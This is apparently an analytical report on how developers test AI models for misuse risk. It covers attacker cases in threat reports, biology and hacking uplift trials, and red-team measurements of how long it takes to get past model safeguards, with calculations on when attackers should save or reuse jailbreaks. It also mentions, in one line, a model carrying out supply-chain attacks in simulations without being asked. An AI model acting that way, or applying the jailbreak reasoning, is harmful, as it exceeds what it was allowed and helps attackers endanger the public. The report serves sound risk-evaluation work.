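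The frameworks also focus more on the attacker than on the target. OpenAI's High threshold and the attack that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete both involve well-defended targets. The FortiGate attacker also failed against such targets, but broke into more than 600 devices by avoiding them. Suppose an attacker using a model can break into one network in a thousand. A test on 20 networks would record no break-ins about 98% of the time (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98), but an attacker who tried 100,000 networks would get into about 100.

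For biology, the frameworks mostly name novices as the attackers, while the five cases Anthropic published involve working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. In another case, someone used Claude Opus 5 through an unauthorised reseller to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

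These cases are a reason to add experts to biology tests, but not to drop novices. The classifiers exist mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so a novice may be blocked before there is much to report. Anthropic also searches for some of its cases in places where it will find scientists. One search covered 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

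An attacker can also be an expert in one field and a beginner in another. Anthropic found a weapons group in northern Yemen that could already build rockets but used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code. Claude refused many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

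### Who is missing from the record

Threat reports describe attackers who got caught. Amazon learned so much about the FortiGate attacker because of the open server, and a more careful attacker would have left far less to find. Investigations that start from such mistakes tend to find careless attackers, who may also be less skilled.

The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Companies can also have a commercial interest in alarming readers. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google's summary of the November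 findings, also promotes the company's own defence product.

Even a complete list of reported attackers would not show how much a model helps beginners, because the reports leave out people who tried and made little progress. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 100 experts try to misuse a model, and 10 beginners and 50 experts get far enough for investigators to describe them. All 60 may look equally skilled in the reports, although only 1% of the beginners got that far, compared with 50% of the experts.

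This affects the best-known finding of Guru and colleagues, that technical skill is a weak guide to risk. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. When they left skill out of the score, the score's correlation with skill was only 0.28. The trade magazine ITPro reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. AI therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between less and more skilled attackers who get far enough to be banned, but these figures are not evidence that an average beginner is nearly as dangerous as an average expert.

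An attacker's skill level is also a judgement by investigators. They usually see only the finished work, and a model can make a beginner's work look professional. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Amazon's assessment is unusually well supported because it had the attacker's own record of what went wrong.

Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in any developer's logs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Investigators sometimes find open-weight models on victims' systems. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a group linked to China set up such models in the cloud accounts of research institutions it had hacked, to get round commercial providers' blocks. Even with hosted models, a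 developer may see only part of an operation. A platform for virologists that Anthropic investigated used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

### Attackers who wait

Some capable attackers may be missing because they have not attacked yet. Using a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to notice and fix it, and a later model will be more useful to an attacker than today's. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when it would pay to wait. It assumes that the chance a saved jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. It also assumes that models double in capability every *τ* months, and that each doubling adds as much value as one use of the jailbreak would bring today. The expected value of waiting *t* months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then

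*U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*)

The first factor shrinks as the jailbreak gets older, and the second grows as models improve. Their product is largest at *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at zero if that is negative. The essay takes *τ* as roughly 4.3 months, based on the testing organisation METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Waiting is then better than attacking immediately if the half-life *h* is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months and can expect about 1.9 times as much as from an immediate attack.

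Nobody knows the half-life of a jailbreak. The essay cites an estimate that unknown software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but jailbreaks for hosted models may not last nearly as long, because the developer can change the safeguards at any time. The calculation also treats the attack as a single event. An attacker who can use a jailbreak quietly for months has less reason to save it, and a criminal who needs money this month may not be able to wait.

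The recorded criminals do seem impatient. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways, and meanwhile kept attacking with the models it could already use. State-backed groups have steadier funding and are used to keeping software flaws in reserve, so the argument is more convincing when applied to them.

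Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Good safeguards could explain this, but attackers may also be waiting, or Anthropic may not have noticed them. A lack of recorded misuse therefore doesn't prove that a developer's safeguards work.

### Revising an attacker profile

A published case can show that a certain kind of attacker exists, so it is a good reason to add an attacker to the tests or increase the resources of one already included. A lack of published cases is weak grounds for removing one. The table shows how a tester might revise an invented profile of a lone beginner in cybercrime after reading the 2026 reports.

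| Setting | Old profile | Revised profile | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hacking | Can run standard tools | No change | The FortiGate attacker could do this but could not repair failed attempts |
| AI tools | A chatbot | A programming agent and a ready-made attack framework | Several groups that Anthropic caught used public frameworks |
| Money for the model | $500 | No fixed limit | The French-speaking activist used stolen access for a month |
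| Time | One week | Six weeks | The FortiGate campaign lasted 39 days |
| Targets | One well-defended network | Many networks, most of them poorly defended | The FortiGate attacker skipped difficult victims |

Changing the assumption about money can greatly raise the attacker's estimated chance of success. Google considers the cost of good models one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security, and stolen access keys remove that barrier because someone else gets the bill. If an attempt costs $5, a beginner with $500 can make 100 attempts. With stolen keys and one attempt an hour, the same person can make 720 in a month. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from about 39% to about 97%.

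An attacker's own notes on what failed are a good basis for setting the skill level in a profile. Code that looks machine-written is weaker evidence, because it shows that the attacker used a model but gives little indication of what they could have done without one. A label such as "low-level" is weaker still, unless the company explains how it chose the label.

The cases also go out of date quickly. The FortiGate attacker used the models of early 2026, and a beginner with a newer one might get past the points where that attacker gave up. A tester can check this by building a harmless copy of the kind of network the attacker targeted and recruiting people who can run standard tools but can't write exploits. One group would use a model from the time of the attack, and the other would use the new model. If the second group can fix the problems that stopped the real attacker, the developer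 should assume that a beginner can now attack better-defended networks too.

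## Measuring how much the model helps users of different skill

The most direct way to find out what a model adds is to give some beginners an old model and others a new one, as in the test proposed for the FortiGate case, but this is slow and expensive. More often, developers set the model questions or tasks and mark its answers automatically, or ask experts to work with it and judge how useful it was. These methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same model, partly because each is based on a different assumption about the attacker, which usually nobody writes down.

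### The attacker each method assumes

The Virology Capabilities Test, a typical automated test, has 322 questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved.

Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and had already picked out the details that matter. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, and often can't tell when the answer is wrong. The test therefore assumes an attacker who can describe a problem as well as a specialist, and its scores don't mean that a beginner using one of these models can outperform a virologist. People often treat the scores as predictions about novices anyway, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues observe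 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

Question sets also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer reveal anything new about models, and that recent gains come mostly on hard tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A small rise in a model's average score could therefore hide a large rise on these hard tasks. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer question set, criticises older ones for testing factual recall instead of realistic misuse. It also finds that automatic graders lack the expertise to judge scientific answers well.

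Expert red-teaming avoids some of these problems. In this kind of red-teaming, experts probe what the model knows rather than try to break its safeguards, and they can ask follow-up questions, which a fixed test doesn't allow. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a review of this kind in biology. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, the experts' median rating of the model's uplift was 2 out of 4, and none gave the top rating.

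Experts play the attacker in such a review, even if the developer's framework is about novices. An experienced virologist can only guess whether a beginner could follow the model's instructions. There is usually no comparison group either, so the experts have to imagine how far they would have got with a search engine. Developers still rely on the experts' judgement, especially about the strongest attackers. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that this conclusion rests mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

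Developers can measure how much a model helps, instead of guessing, by running an uplift trial, in which people of a chosen skill level try a task with and without the model. The participants stand in for the attacker. They are usually students who answered an advertisement, work for an hourly wage and stop when the session ends. A determined attacker would probably work harder, but it isn't obvious whether that would make the model's contribution larger or smaller.

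### Getting the most out of the model

Whichever method testers use, they need a version of the model that rarely refuses. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 hazardous questions but refuses 50 of those 60. Testers who use the public version will record a score of 10, and a later jailbreak could raise it to 60.

Gupta and colleagues list earlier trials that took this precaution. In 2024, OpenAI gave some participants a research version of GPT-4, and Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3, trained to help with requests the public version would refuse. Hong and colleagues used models from three companies with the safety classifiers switched off.

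Testers also vary the model's instructions, tools and number of attempts. However thorough they are, they measure only the best result among the methods they tried:

best score among methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

A test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If three set-ups produce scores of 40, 52 and 47, the model can score at least 52, and an attacker with better software might get it to score 65.

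The bound holds only if the score is accurate. A model can score above its real ability if it saw the questions in training or made lucky guesses on a short test. The argument also applies only to the model's capability, not to uplift, which depends on the people using it too. A trial may overstate how far a real beginner would get if it gives participants a stocked laboratory, or understate it if it recruits people who use the model badly.

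### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

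The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using models. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

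The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner.

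Because so few people completed the sequence, the researchers afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models probably helped a little, but the interval also includes a small hindrance. This estimate deserves less trust than a planned one, because the researchers added it after seeing the data and could have combined the results in other ways. However, at 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with language models had got that far, which also suggests that the models helped.

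Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Novices at a computer

A trial by Scale AI, a company that tests models, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had a much more striking result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. (This Zhang is not the one who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long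 task each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The two measures differ little at such low rates, but the same odds ratio would raise a group that already scored 50% to only 81%.

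The gain was large in either case. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices apparently had longer on many tasks. Scale AI says it tracked the novices' progress at 30-minute intervals. Also, only ten people answered the written questions, so ten others might have done noticeably better or worse.

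The models often scored higher by themselves than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, presumably because the novices prompted the models poorly or rejected correct answers. A developer who tests only the model would therefore overestimate what these novices can do with it. Testing only the novices would underestimate an attacker who has learned to use the model well.

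### Attack plans written from scratch or revised

Participants in Amazon's study planned attacks on paper. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans. All had the limited training described earlier. Each received a scenario with a fixed weapon, target and budget. The budget was $7,500 in every field except nuclear. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether a model had helped.

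One group of participants used the model from the start, in a single six-hour session. Another had only a search engine. A third made a plan with the search engine and returned for a second day to revise it with the model. This let Amazon measure what it calls generative uplift (how much the model helps someone who starts without a plan) and revisionist uplift (how much the model improves an existing plan).

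Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met this standard, and biology caused the least concern. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science.

One weakness of the test of revised plans is that participants who returned had four more hours and a night to think, as well as the model. Some of them would have improved their plans with a search engine alone, and the study had no group that revised its plans that way. The comparison of new plans is cleaner, and requiring a pass on both tests somewhat reduces the risk of a false alarm.

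The study also gives a reason not to rely on the quality of a model's answers to measure how much it helps users. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, but in three of the four fields the participants' plans did not improve enough to count. Some participants may have found similar information with a search engine, and others may have failed to turn good instruction into a better plan.

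Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem, updated its content moderation and repeated the test. The new version no longer exceeded the limits. However, a model that refuses to help can score the same as one that can't, so the second result is weaker evidence about the model's capability than the first.

### Why the results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
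|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written questions and programming tasks | A written attack plan |
| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Six hours, plus four for those who revised |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly leading models of mid-2025 | One unnamed model before its release |
| Practice with models | A four-hour course | Mixed; some had tested models before | Mixed, spread roughly evenly across groups |
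| Comparison group | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet, with AI tools forbidden | A traditional search engine |
| Measure of success | Completing three tasks in sequence | Correct answers | Experts' scores, with a minimum improvement |

The first two trials used models of about the same generation and similar comparison groups, so neither factor can explain much of the gap between their results. Differences in the kind of work and in how success was measured are more likely explanations.

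The usual explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how whose absence also held back past weapons programmes. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing many times. Text from a chatbot is a poor substitute for that, so it makes sense that participants preferred YouTube.

But the details of the laboratory trial don't fit this explanation very well. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes a lot of manual skill and which more than half of the novices managed without a model. Models did badly at DNA assembly, where participants needed correct sequences and a correct list of materials. Both can be written down, but the models often got them wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible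 but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND researchers later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

So lack of manual skill was only part of the problem, and perhaps not the larger part. A newer model that gives correct sequences could remove one of the obstacles even if people still learn manual skills the same way. This is a reason for developers not to rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

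A sequence of tasks is also harder to complete than a single task. Each correct answer on a test earns a point, but someone who completes only two of three laboratory tasks has failed the sequence. If someone has a 50% chance of completing each task, their chance of completing all three is 12.5%.

The participants' skill with models probably mattered too, though the evidence is mixed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, so they never asked a model to look at their cells. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully. Getting useful answers may take a particular kind of skill, which four hours of training may not teach.

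Extra time can reduce or increase uplift. In the laboratory, the group with models was quicker at growing cells, so extra time could give people without models a chance to catch up. On computer tasks, however, the scores of people with models tended to rise the longer they worked, while the others' scores barely changed.

One task in the Scale AI trial suggests how much the results can depend on what materials the comparison group has. Both groups received the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the group without models scored 58.2%, slightly above the 53.4% scored by the group with models. The paper may have supplied most of what a model would otherwise have added. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive.

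The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. None of the three trials tested this properly. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of earlier biology experience on how much models helped, but their trial admitted only people with very little laboratory practice. Repeating the trial with second-year and final-year biology students would help settle the question.

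### What a trial with 153 people can rule out

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task without a model and 10% can with one. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.10 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, whereas the laboratory trial had groups of 76 and 77.

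The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the advisers and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers calculate that, at the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

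The statement "models gave no significant uplift" is therefore true but easy to misread. The data on the core tasks are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without them, or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial of this size would probably miss a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, which would mean 50 more successes if 1,000 people attempted an attack.

The trial provides firmer evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory and no safety classifiers. Only four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence, so the true success rate for such people under these conditions is probably below 13%. This result could reasonably have given a developer some comfort in 2025, although real attackers may have more than eight weeks.

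Applying this conclusion to a model released in late 2026 would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models, and people's skill at using them, keep improving. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Amazon's negative results need the same care. In biology, it compared 49 new plans made with the model to 90 made without it. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, and Amazon's correction for testing many measures at once makes that minimum larger. The comparison could have missed a smaller improvement.

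In a laboratory trial with 870 people, each working 156 hours, participants would work about 136,000 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their pay would come to $3.4 million, before the cost of staff or materials. A laboratory that handles 153 people at a time would need six rounds of eight weeks, or nearly a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

Trials of easier tasks are cheaper. If 20% of novices can complete a shorter task unaided, a trial needs only about 82 people per group to detect a doubling to 40%. Recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, also gets more information from the same people. But someone who gets further may still fail in the end, so developers would have to judge how much a gain on one step adds to the chance of completing the whole task. Several short trials, each covering a different step that has stopped past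 attackers, seem a better use of money than one very large trial that finishes too late.

### Trials with 2026 models

Few published trials have used 2026 models, and none appears to have had novices use one in a physical laboratory. Amazon doesn't name the model it tested, so readers can't tell how it compares with models now on sale.

The best evidence comes from two uplift trials in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card, one on writing virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe. Biologists with doctorates did both trials on paper. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk chapter, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, reviewers found no plan that both benefited greatly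 from the model and was likely to succeed.

The trend toward fewer critical failures is worrying, but these figures should be read with caution because people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with its predecessor. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or the difference of one error may be due to chance. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 is larger, but it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps beyond a search engine.

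By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Since experts seem to be approaching a working protocol, the lack of laboratory trials with trained people is now a more serious gap than the lack of another novice trial.

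### Cheaper tests for chemistry and hacking

Scale AI published DualChem, a much cheaper kind of test, in October 2026 with CAISSI, a US government testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The questions are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

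Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to find out how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that directly, because it tests models, not people. It has no comparison group using a search engine, so a correct answer might be one anybody could have found in a textbook. It also can't show whether a person would understand the answer or be able to do the lab work.

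The same DualChem score of 67% also means different things for different users. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the model gets each one right 67% of the time, independently of the others. A novice who follows every instruction has about a 2% chance (0.67¹⁰) of getting a fully correct procedure. A trained chemist who catches and corrects half of the errors has about a 16% chance (0.835¹⁰).

Such a test is most useful for screening. A developer can run it on every new model and save the expensive trials for models whose scores rise sharply.

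Hacking tests can come closer to measuring the real outcome, since a computer can check whether an attack works. *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities into analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and writing an exploit. For a selected subset, it runs the model's work in a closed environment to check whether it is correct. It also scores how much an answer reduces the effort still needed to misuse it. The FortiGate attacker, who could not repair a failed exploit, would have had much more left to do than the two engineering students in Changsha, so a developer still has to decide whose effort the score should represent.

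## Testing how much skill and time it takes to get past the safeguards

A safeguard test estimates how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the public product. Testers often report this as the time a skilled person took to find a jailbreak. That time depends on who the person was and on the rules of the test, and can differ greatly from the effort an ordinary attacker would need.

### How a safeguard test is set up

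Testers begin with a list of requests that the model should refuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, says that AISI's testers try to extract answers that break the developer's own policies. OpenAI says its policies defined what counted as biological misuse when AISI tested the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Such tests don't cover requests that the developer permits, even if others might consider them dangerous.

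Another organisation's list of prompts can give a very different result. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused only 66% of the biology prompts that SecureBio considered high-risk, while the best models refuse more than 90%. An attacker needs no jailbreak for the other third, so getting past the safeguards on those prompts takes no time. Some of the answers may have been fairly harmless, since SecureBio also found that their riskiness varied a good deal.

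Testers then have to decide what counts as success. AISI looks for a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak can make the answers worse. A pupil who tricks the homework tutor into writing an essay gains little if the essay is full of mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check. OpenAI first measures how much more forbidden help the model gives when jailbroken, then how much worse it performs. For hacking, OpenAI measures this drop in performance on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

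OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 card that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. This is true if one failure ends the attack. A universal jailbreak that works 99% of the time would get an attacker through 50 exchanges in about 60% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, each with an 80% chance of working, would get through about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰). But an attacker who can try again after each refusal needs only about 63 tries on average to get through all 50 exchanges (50 ÷ 0.8), plus the time to think of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's argument therefore works best if the developer also closes accounts after repeated refusals.

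The testers' access affects the result too. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms and gave them a testing interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer to get past the safeguards.

Testers who work with the developer presumably don't lose their accounts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system before it gave dangerous instructions. If a developer closed an account after every 200 suspicious prompts, an attacker who needed 4,000 would use up 20 accounts. But a patient attacker can keep going for months after a tester's contract has ended.

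A complete result would include all these conditions. For example, two jailbreaking specialists might work for up to 40 hours each, with ten accounts and no inside knowledge, on 100 forbidden biology requests. They would succeed if they got answers to at least 80 of them, with at least 90% of the accuracy the model has without safeguards. If they succeeded after 30 hours, readers could interpret that figure. The times AISI and others have published come with far less detail.

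### How long AISI's experts took

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, gave further figures in a talk that month (Davies, 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*), and The Star reported a newer figure in May 2026.

| Model | Forbidden requests | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
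| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse; other harms | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent models from two developers | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours | Davies |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |

AISI reports a 40-fold improvement, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. This is good news, but part of the increase reflects a difference in the work. On the older model, the expert found and used a public attack, while on the newer one, the expert had to develop a new attack. A developer could produce a similar jump by blocking the known attacks, even if new ones were no harder to invent than before. Each time also comes from a single test, and another expert might have needed three hours or fifteen. Davies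 calls time a rough metric.

The third row of the table matters most for anyone reading a system card. Getting past the same model's safeguards took five hours for requests about biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put much more work into the biology safeguards, which included classifiers that look only for that kind of misuse. A statement that a model has robust safeguards may therefore be true for biology but false for fraud or hacking.

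More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in the models' general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes the progress in safeguards mainly to deliberate investment by the companies, so a developer can't assume that safeguards will improve with each new model unless it keeps investing in them.

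The six hours in 2026 may mean that hacking now gets some of the protection that biology got earlier. This is uncertain because The Star reports only that the chatbot gave hacking tips, which could be anything from general advice to a working exploit. The security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of tests before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI fixed those it learned of.

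AISI does not appear to have published how long it took to get past the safeguards of any model released in autumn 2026. Its red team's posts from those months cover other subjects, such as the supply-chain attacks that Astra carried out in simulations without being asked. Most public information about Astra's safeguards comes from OpenAI's card. The four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

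OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, but it does say that part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. The figure for GPT-5.6 was 700,000 hours. The lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less, because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs, which OpenAI says have become more efficient.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI generated the attacks with programs it had told to get past its earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a program it had not used in training. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who picked 20 of these jailbreaks at random would have about an 83% chance that at least one worked (1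 − 0.915²⁰). The product's classifiers, which OpenAI left out of this test, might still block the answer.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

AISI's times are for the person who finds a jailbreak. Everybody after that can copy it. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search has cost about 25 seconds per user (25,200 seconds ÷ 1,000). The full cost for each user is

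time per user = (time to find it ÷ number of users) + time to copy it

AISI's ten-minute result roughly indicates how long it takes to copy a jailbreak, since that expert was using a public attack. With 1,000 users, the total time per user is about 10 minutes and 25 seconds. If the developer makes the jailbreak take ten times as long to find, or 70 hours, the total rises only to about 14 minutes per user.

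AISI expects, surely rightly, that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice can use someone else's. Hardly any of the attackers that developers worry about most would develop their own. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people and small groups who attack many poorly defended targets, and they are more likely to look for a jailbreak online than to take a day to invent one. Testers who only ask novices to get past the safeguards on their own will overestimate how well the safeguards work against novices. They should also give novices the best jailbreak an expert has found and see what they can get with it.

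Making jailbreaks harder to find still helps, because fewer people can find them. If 500 people are able to find a universal jailbreak for a model, and each has a 1% chance of finding and publishing one in a given month, the chance that at least one appears that month is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If better safeguards reduce the 500 people to 20, the chance falls to about 18%. A rise in expert time from ten minutes to seven hours may therefore matter a great deal because it reduces the number of people who can find a jailbreak, even though attackers who use a published one don't have to spend seven hours themselves.

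Copying a jailbreak also doesn't give the user the skill to act on the answers. AISI warns that a high rate of compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answers may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to understand. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices had models with the safety classifiers switched off, and very few completed the work. Estimating the danger from a jailbreak requires measuring both how much effort it takes to get the answers and how much the answers help the people who get them.

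### How long a jailbreak keeps working

Developers can reply that the 1,000 users will never get to use the jailbreak. OpenAI fixes reported jailbreaks, has a 24-hour response team for new findings, and can ban the accounts that used a jailbreak. The most drastic response is to suspend the model, as happened to Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak.

The effect of fast fixes is easy to calculate if jailbreaks appear one at a time. Let *L* be the average number of days that a jailbreak works, and *T* the average number of days between a fix and the next jailbreak. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

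*L* ÷ (*L* + *T*)

If a new jailbreak appears 30 days after each fix and the developer takes 30 days to fix it, attackers have a working jailbreak half of the time. If the developer takes two days, attackers have one about 6% of the time. For an open-weight model, a jailbreak keeps working indefinitely on downloaded copies because the developer can't change them.

Keeping gaps in the safeguards short protects better against slow attacks than fast ones. OpenAI assumes that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems as they came up. With access for two days a month, that person could ask for a full set of instructions but couldn't ask about problems in the lab that hadn't happened yet. A hacker may need much less time. The agents that Google observed stealing login details finished in under six hours, so a similar attack would fit within a two-day gap.

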